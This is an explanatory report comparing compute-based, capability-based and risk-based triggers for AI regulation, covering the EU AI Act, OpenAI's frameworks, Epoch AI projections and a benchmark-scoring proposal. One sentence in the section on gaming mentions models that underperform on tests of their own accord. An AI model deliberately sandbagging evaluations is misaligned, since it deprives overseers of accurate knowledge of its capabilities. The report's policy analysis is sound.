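# General-capability triggers and domain-specific triggers in AI governance

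## What a trigger is and what it can measure

Governments and AI developers put extra duties on only some AI models, so every such rule needs a test to identify them. Two tests in use today measure very different things. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) poses a systemic risk, roughly a danger of large-scale harm to society, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its own models, uses a test of capability instead. Its biological safeguards become compulsory once a model can give "novice" actors, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

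An official can apply the first test with simple arithmetic, before anyone has observed what the model can do. OpenAI's staff can apply the second only once the model exists, and they have to judge how much help is meaningful compared with what a novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

Both tests are triggers, meaning tests in a law or company policy that set off a duty once a model meets them. Most triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. In the AI Act the quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations such as addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024),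 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a single NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. About a thousand of these chips would have to run at that speed for a year to reach the AI Act's threshold.

Regulators use the operation count as an easily measured proxy for a model's ability, because models with more training compute tend to be more able. A general-capability trigger is keyed to a proxy for overall ability, such as training compute or an average score on benchmarks (standardised tests for models). A domain-specific trigger is keyed to a single dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons or with cyberattacks.

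General and domain-specific triggers can each measure capability either directly or by a crude proxy. The 2023 US executive order on AI, in force until January 2025, set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a second threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second threshold is domain-specific because it targets one danger, but it only counts operations. An average benchmark score is a general measure based on the model's observed performance, but it doesn't show how capable the model is in biology in particular.

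### Compute, capability and risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the options into three types and assigns each a different role.

A compute threshold is a limit on training compute. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, that requires the developer to add safety measures. A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. For example, the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage might not be allowed to rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have used such limits for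 decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The three differ in how directly they measure the risk of harm. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with loss (a measure of the model's prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is tight. The last is loose because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. So a capability threshold is also a proxy for risk, though a closer one than a compute threshold.

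Koessler and colleagues therefore give each measure a different role. Compute should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capability should be the key trigger for further safety measures, up to and including a pause. Risk would be the ideal basis for the decision, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, then trace how a capability could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the harm would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses as the main basis for its decisions.

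A company that sets its biology and hacking triggers separately, by intuition, may accept far more risk in one domain than in the other without noticing. Basing both triggers on estimated risk lets the company compare them in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. But a company that has to stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

### The measure and the duty

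Arguments about triggers often confuse what the rule measures with what a developer must do once a model meets the test. The developer may have to notify a regulator that the model exists, test the model, add safeguards, or halt development. The same measure can trigger very different duties. The American order required reporting above a compute threshold, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that would trigger a pause.

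| Rule or proposal | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Notice to the government; reports on security and on test results |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Notice, testing, reduction of risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, "High" biological threshold | Meaningful help to a novice with a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
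| OpenAI, "Critical" biological threshold | Help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or production of a threat without human intervention | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Training compute | A pause |

The heaviest duties have already been applied in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that by 1 September further tests had persuaded the company that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks that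 summer. However, the threshold does not fully explain this slowdown, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to both the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

How much a trigger can fairly require of developers depends on how good its measure is. Suppose twenty models cross a compute threshold, but only two could really help a poisoner. If the duty is to answer a regulator's questions, eighteen developers do unnecessary paperwork, but the regulator learns which two models need attention, which partly makes up for the crude measure. If the duty is to withdraw the model, eighteen harmless products leave the market. Nobody then has a reason to test the withdrawn models, so the mistake is likely to go uncorrected.

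As a general principle, Heim and Koessler argue that requirements based on cruder proxies should be less burdensome and less definitive than those based on better ones. American environmental regulators already work this way with contaminated land. They first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and do a full risk assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler would still allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as guarding a model against theft, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

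Not everyone accepts the principle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for a compute-triggered pause because tests for dangerous capabilities do not cover unknown ways of failing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist made a related proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, and to base those limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Such a limit would be a general-capability trigger for a halt.

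The two camps disagree mostly about how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who thinks a single unforeseen disaster could be irreversible will accept many unnecessary pauses to avoid it. But a crude measure also lets dangerous models through, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges this and proposes using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time.

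### Missed cases and needless catches

A trigger can fail to catch a dangerous model (a missed case) or catch a harmless one (a needless catch). For a given measure, lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed cases but more needless catches.

Whether a trigger has made either error depends on the rule's purpose. A rule against biological weapons does not need to cover a model that excels at mathematics but knows no biology, though a rule about economic disruption perhaps should. *The California Report* therefore advises policymakers to start from a threshold that matches their purpose. Test results on the relevant ability suit a rule against misuse, while the number of commercial users might suit a rule about society's dependence on a model.

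When the evidence is unclear, the rule-maker has to choose which kind of error to prefer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety. Both practices reduce missed cases at the expense of catching more models unnecessarily.

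General-capability triggers face a further difficulty because capability may be multidimensional, meaning that a model can be good at one thing and poor at another, so no single number describes what it can do. Two invented models, Alder and Birch, illustrate this with their scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.

| | Biology | Hacking | Mathematics | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
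| Alder | 85 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Birch | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose that a model starts to give a novice real help with a biological weapon at a biology score of 70, and that nothing else in the table is dangerous. Alder is then dangerous and Birch is harmless. A trigger set at an average score of 60 misses Alder, while one set at 45 catches Alder but also catches Birch needlessly. No threshold on the average can separate them, because their averages are the same. A trigger set at a biology score of 70 catches Alder but not Birch.

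But a domain-specific trigger works only if it covers the domain in which a model is dangerous. Suppose that hacking is also dangerous above 70, and that Alder's scores for biology and hacking are swapped. Its average is still 50, but the biology trigger now misses it.

A model like Alder is plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance on a broad suite of general benchmarks, but acknowledges that some systems, such as those trained on certain kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly overall. The strength of this objection to general triggers depends on how many real models resemble Alder, which is an empirical question.

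### Standards for comparing triggers

A trigger should produce few false positives and few false negatives. It also has to be affordable and give results in time to act on them, since even a perfectly accurate test offers no protection if nobody can pay for it or the result arrives a year late.

A trigger's cost includes the expense of running the test and the burden the duty places on developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Counting operations is cheap, but finding out whether a model helps novices with pathogens can take human experts and outside evaluators.

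A duty cannot take effect until someone has the measurement that triggers it, so a rule that requires a secure site for a training run must use a measurement available before the run. *The California Report* calls the point when a measurement becomes available the determination time. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for the chips, but it can test a model only once the model exists, and it learns the effect on society only after release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that rules keyed to specific capabilities would be more direct, but still favours compute because people often learn what a system can do only after its training or even its release.

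A trigger resists gaming if it is hard for a developer to get under the threshold while keeping the capability the threshold is meant to catch. Heim and Koessler think compute does well here, because a developer who cuts it will generally get a weaker model, whereas a developer could lower a benchmark score without weakening the model. OpenAI's framework also provides for models that underperform on tests of their own accord. But two gaps in existing rules reduce compute's advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it surveys attaches a duty to the compute a model uses when answering, although extra compute at that stage is one way to reach frontier capability while staying below the training threshold.

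Legal certainty means that a developer can tell in advance whether the rule applies to it. Even a numerical compute threshold does not fully provide this, because there is no standard method for measuring training compute. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to refine a model later, while Heim and Koessler would exclude it. Capability triggers are vaguer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which may work for a company but would give a court very little on which to base a decision.

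The remaining standard is whether a trigger covers hazards that nobody has listed. OpenAI's framework closely tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A danger can be added only if someone can already describe how it would lead to severe harm and devise a test for it, which is impossible for a danger no one has thought of. A count of operations isn't tied to any particular danger, so it can catch a large model as readily when its dangers are unforeseen as when they are familiar.

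## Training compute as a stand-in for general capability

Anyone who knows two numbers about a language model can estimate its training compute. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The other is D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The usual estimate of training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

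For a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would fall below the threshold, at 9.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model has 405 billion parameters, so that figure implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

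A second method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run and the share of the rated speed they actually achieve. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites an analysis of leaked data, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full rated speed, the chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies that they ran at about a third of their rated speed.

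### What goes into the count

The formula describes pre-training, the one long run that produces the basic model. Nobody has settled what else the total should include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI.

Heim and Koessler (2024) would also leave out fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and other post-training, for practical reasons. At the time, these usually added about 1% to the total, and other companies fine-tune the same model so often that measuring compute again each time would be a heavy burden. The 1% figure soon went out of date. From around September 2024, developers began to put far more compute into post-training "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why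 GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months.

The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines on general-purpose models that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by another model), but only if the data isn't publicly available. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A developer who merges the weights (the trained parameters) of several models must add up the compute behind each. Failed experiments don't count, nor does training a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. The estimate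 need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that is actually just over the threshold.

These rules can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. The model exceeds 10²⁵ operations by the Commission's count but not by Heim and Koessler's. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that significantly changes another company's model takes on a provider's duties, and the Commission assumes a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute.

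### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to choose which models get a closer look. They argue that compute tracks capability, that developers can measure it cheaply and outsiders can verify it, and that it is known before training ends. A developer who cuts compute to escape regulation also gets a weaker model. Compute tracks spending too, and they put the cost of the chips at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a high enough threshold doesn't affect startups and universities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a similar list and adds that nobody can train a model without compute.

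Training compute has a strong effect on general capability, but models trained with similar amounts of compute can still differ widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with their training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of success by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. Differences in compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Even within one company, after an adjustment for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as a model at the 90th percentile to get the same score.

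Mertens and colleagues also break down the scores of the top models and report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. For GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period they studied, it accounted for 88% of the score. Developers evidently reached the top by using more compute, but two models with similar compute may still differ in ability. The gap in efficiency between models was 186-fold on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 41-fold on a broad average. Compute therefore seems to be a weaker guide to a single skill, such as a dangerous one that worries a regulator, than to average performance across many skills.

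Their data stop in March 2025. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. Heim and Koessler had allowed for this possibility, citing estimates that post-training could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, but they did not expect it to let models skip several generations. They may still be right about that. But a factor of ten is already large for a legal threshold, since the EU and American thresholds differ by that much.

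Developers can easily measure the compute used to train their models, but outsiders have difficulty estimating it. Many companies publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for a good part of its list of large models. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an official has to infer compute this way, it has no clear advantage over using the benchmark scores directly.

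Heim and Koessler respond that cloud companies can confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) add that a regulator could check whether a developer's chip records agree with its parameter and token counts. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. All of these measures are feasible, but a regulator has to set them up first.

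The claim about timing is the strongest. Erben and colleagues propose that a developer should notify the regulator when it commits the resources for a large run, before pre-training begins. The notification date is less clear when a developer keeps updating a model, because post-training can raise total compute above the threshold months after the planned run. Erben and colleagues also find it increasingly hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one.

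Heim and Koessler count better algorithms as ordinary progress, not evasion. But a model below the threshold is equally dangerous whether or not its developer meant to avoid regulation. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that developers want to use less compute even without a law, because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them one more reason. Ball contrasts them with banks, which want to grow even though the rules get stricter as they do. As evidence of how fast efficiency improves, Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

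### Getting under the line

Better algorithms are the slowest way for capable models to fall below a compute threshold, and the hardest to stop. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. With smaller developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. A score of 15% is low, and the models involved were far below any legal threshold, so progress near the frontier may be slower. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites existing estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Even at those rates, two years after a model trained with 10²⁵ operations appears, another developer could match it with between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3.1 × 10²⁴. If the first model was dangerous, a threshold of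 10²⁵ would miss a second model that is equally dangerous.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", is faster. The student gains much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared two ways of training small models on equal compute budgets, and distilling reasoning from a stronger model gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and compute at both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Models of this size are far below the legal thresholds. By the formula above, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times as many as Llama 3.1-405B used.

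If a student model retains its teacher's most dangerous knowledge after distillation, a compute threshold can again miss a dangerous model. The Commission's guidelines make this more likely by leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. The harm is smaller if one company trains both models, because it has already had to test the teacher and knows what to look for in the student. A different company that distils from the teacher's outputs may not have done any testing.

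Developers can also shift compute from training to answering. A reasoning model may write thousands of words to work through a single question, or try many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* suggests, as an illustration, that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute to answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates from data that reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training become $20 million and $2 million. In those proportions, a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need about 5.4 × 10²⁴, which puts it below the EU's threshold with the same ability.

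Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of the thresholds, proposed also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which produces reasoning models) and perhaps the compute used for answering. A developer can add up the compute for reinforcement learning because it is part of training, but the compute for answering depends on the user. A model that fails at a task in one attempt may succeed if given a thousand, and when the developer has to decide whether the rule applies, nobody knows how many attempts a future user will make.

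### How a fixed line ages

As chips get cheaper, more and more models cross a fixed compute threshold, even though better methods let some capable models stay below it. Heim and Koessler cite a trend of compute per dollar doubling about every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $4 million today.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used Epoch AI's data to model the distribution of training compute across future releases, and forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028.

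The 10²⁶ threshold is following the same pattern a few years later. No known model had crossed it when the US executive order introduced it in 2023, and xAI's Grok-3 became the first known model to do so in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many more models would cross it under a median scenario that continued past trends and under two more extreme scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
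|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Notable models above 10²⁶ by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Notable models released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

These numbers are probably too low for a regulator's purposes. They cover only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and all versions built on one pre-training run are counted as a single model. Epoch AI found that, well below the frontier, the number of models could easily be four times the number it counts as notable.

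The largest training runs have grown less steadily than the projections might suggest. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed many of them to serve its users. Growth since 2020 has still been steep, at about fivefold a year according to a summary by Epoch AI, which lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

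Some of the extra models that the threshold covers surely don't need to be covered. Epoch AI's list includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which it suspects of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, and which would be of little use to someone building a biological weapon. Whether a language model needs to be covered depends on what makes it dangerous. A language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today is further behind the frontier than one from 2023 was, but it is more capable because algorithms have improved. Covering it is unnecessary if the danger comes from doing something that no earlier model could do. But if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of skill, today's model may be more dangerous than those the threshold was set for, and the regulator has a larger number of dangerous models to deal with.

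### A line that moves with the largest run

The obvious way to limit the growing number of models that qualify is to define the threshold relative to the frontier, say at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models a year would qualify in 2030 (bottom row of the table), while 235 models in total would have crossed 10²⁶ by then.

Heim has moved in this direction since the 2024 paper with Koessler. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and recommended using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They added that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. This more modest use of compute is easier to defend, because if an improvement in algorithms reaches every developer at once, ranking models by compute still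 roughly matches ranking them by ability. The compute ranking becomes unreliable when one company keeps an improvement to itself. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more efficient than others.

A relative threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's training compute would have been 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI roughly estimated at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold could therefore have missed GPT-5, OpenAI's best model, in the month of its release, but the estimate is too rough to rule out that GPT-5 was above it.

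More often, a relative threshold would miss models that catch up later. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a new model with as much compute as today's record falls below a tenth of the record in about 17 months. Such a model would be no safer then than it is now, unless society had used the time to prepare. Ability spreads faster than that. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had matched the hacking ability that the leading closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. A regulator who looks only at the frontier would see a hacking skill when it first appears, but could lose track of it as it spreads to people no company can monitor.

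A relative threshold is also harder to apply than a fixed one. A developer can compare its own total with 10²⁵, but to apply a relative threshold it has to know how much compute its largest competitor used, which companies rarely publish. One company's very large training run could also immediately release all its competitors from their duties, even though their models had not changed.

A relative threshold helps a regulator with few staff spot new dangers early. A fixed threshold suits a danger that people already understand, but only if the regulator keeps lowering it as algorithms improve, which brings in still more models. Heim and Koessler expected pressure to lower thresholds in response to better algorithms and more numerous or capable attackers, and pressure to raise them if evidence shows that the models above them are harmless or if many small developers cross them.

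### The critics and the small developers

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known academic case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, thresholds fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Heim and Koessler conceded some of the difficulties but thought Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, since a threshold that only selects models for inspection doesn't have to mitigate risk by itself.

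This reply holds for harmless models that the filter catches, because an inspection can clear them. But nobody inspects a model that the filter lets through, so dangerous models can still be missed, and most of the new errors in the past two years have been of this kind.

Ball argued that if regulators keep raising the compute threshold to follow the frontier, the rule would apply only to a few large companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If regulators leave the threshold where it is, much of the industry would end up under supervision. Ball preferred technical standards and official guidance on safety testing. Despite its title, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* would let governments keep reporting requirements for the models trained with the most compute. Ball disagreed with Heim and Koessler mainly over whether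 crossing the threshold should also oblige a developer to test.

Transformer argues that dropping compute from the law would hurt the companies that critics of compute thresholds hope to spare. If the law looked only at what models can do, every new model would have to be tested for dangerous capabilities. These tests are slow, and too expensive for many startups, though not for large companies. Most of the effort would go into models that were never likely to be dangerous. With a compute filter, a small developer needs only one multiplication to find that its model is below the threshold. The article concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that the filter misses, but argues that this wouldn't justify the burden.

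This is a convincing argument for having some cheap first filter, but a weaker one for any particular threshold. Small developers escape testing only while they stay below the threshold, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP now costs less than $4 million, so that threshold no longer exempts everyone the Transformer article meant to protect. The article assumed a threshold that rises slowly over time. It also said that it was concerned only with the first appearance of dangerous abilities, and set aside what to do once they reach smaller models.

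More recent critics share the objections raised in 2024 but propose a different remedy. In August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that distillation and reasoning models let equally capable systems fall under different rules. She wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, and to update the definition regularly. This would remove much of the mismatch between compute and danger, but it would also bring back Transformer's problem, because someone would still have to choose which models to test without knowing the results.

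## Measuring general capability directly

Testing every model can be quick and inexpensive if regulators use tests that developers already run. Most developers test each new model on a set of public benchmarks and publish the results. A regulator could combine those results into a single score and attach duties to every model that scores high enough. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published two detailed methods that could do this, in the same collection as the study by Erben and colleagues on compute. Outside experts wrote both, and neither represents the Commission's position.

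*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to identify models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is how the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier question of whether a model counts as general-purpose. A regulator could also use its method to identify the most advanced models by setting a higher threshold.

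### Six benchmarks and one score

Hobbhahn and colleagues begin by choosing benchmarks. Each should be well known, publicly available and broad, or at least add a skill that the others leave out. It should require only about $1,000 and three days of one person's work, and it should be unsaturated, meaning that the best models do not yet score close to the maximum. They suggest six benchmarks and tested the first four on 33 models in early 2025.

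| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score among the 33 models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning, with ten answers to choose from | 81% |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 72% |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a set of mathematics problems | 95% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 97% |
| SWE-Bench-verified (50 tasks) | Repairing real software, working as an agent | not run |
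| MLE-Bench (short version) | Machine-learning engineering, working as an agent | not run |

They then use principal component analysis to decide how much each benchmark should count. Each model is a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it serves as its general score. Each later component is the longest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component accounts for a share of the variance, the total spread of the points. If all the scores were perfectly correlated, the first component would account for 100% of it.

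Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the idea of using principal component analysis to predict language models' performance, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They analysed 77 base models (models without post-training). The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. They interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

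The 97% describes only how closely those models' scores on those benchmarks moved together, and Ruan and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included. None of their benchmarks measured practical help with making a pathogen or breaking into a network. A trigger built on the first component also leaves out the other two. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, the first three components account for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation, so the single score omits nearly a third of it.

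To calculate the score, they first put the benchmarks on a common scale:

Score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i as a fraction, mᵢ is the average result of the 33 models, sᵢ is a measure of how widely their results spread, and wᵢ is the benchmark's weight in the first component. Everything except xᵢ is fixed in advance, so the formula reduces to

Score = 2.60K + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

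where K is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

Mistral Large, a French model from November 2024, scored 0.697, 0.419, 0.556 and 0.866 on the four tests. Weighting these results gives an overall score of 1.812 + 1.370 + 1.279 + 1.715 − 5.25 = 0.926, or 0.942 with unrounded weights. An average model in the sample would score zero.

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, which puts the threshold at 0.99. Mistral Large falls just short of this threshold and would have crossed it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

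Nine of the 33 models reach the capability threshold, but they are not the nine trained with the most compute. Meta used nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, which scores only 0.52. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.11 with less than a fifth as many parameters. A model of that size would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, 50% more than Llama 3.1-405B used.

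Hobbhahn and colleagues would test in tiers to save developers the cost of running all six benchmarks. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt from further testing. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only those that score at least 40% and 45% respectively would take the expensive agent tests. The percentages are illustrative, but on the trial data the first tier alone would have exempted 19 of the 33 models. This largely answers Transformer's objection that capability tests would burden small developers. However, a specialist model with patchy general knowledge would be exempted at the first tier, before anyone had tested it in its specialty.

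The four benchmarks' shares of the total weight range from 0.23 to 0.26, so a plain average would give almost the same ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues note this and recommend a simpler version, with equal weights or weights that the regulator chooses, if the authority wants a method that a wide audience can follow.

### How far to trust the ranking

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their ranking by changing the data and comparing the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau. Tau equals 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Dropping any one of the four benchmarks left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, so at most 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. Dropping two benchmarks left it between 0.80 and 0.88. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, and 5 points gave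 0.91. Removing 20 models at random before calculating the weights gave an average tau of 0.98.

They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes. That seems too generous for a legal test. The sample ranges from o3-mini, one of the best models of its day, to Llama 2-13B, which scored zero on three of the four tests, and almost any method would rank those two correctly. Disputes would arise near the threshold, where Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B score within 0.17 of one another. An error of 2.5 points on GPQA-diamond alone moves a score by 0.08, enough to change Mistral Large's legal status.

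The trial data also contain mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Llama 2-7B, a small and much older model, scores slightly higher on the hardest mathematics problems than OpenAI's o1-preview, which cannot be right. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. They also acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that the components may not be stable or easy to interpret because the populations of models and benchmarks keep changing.

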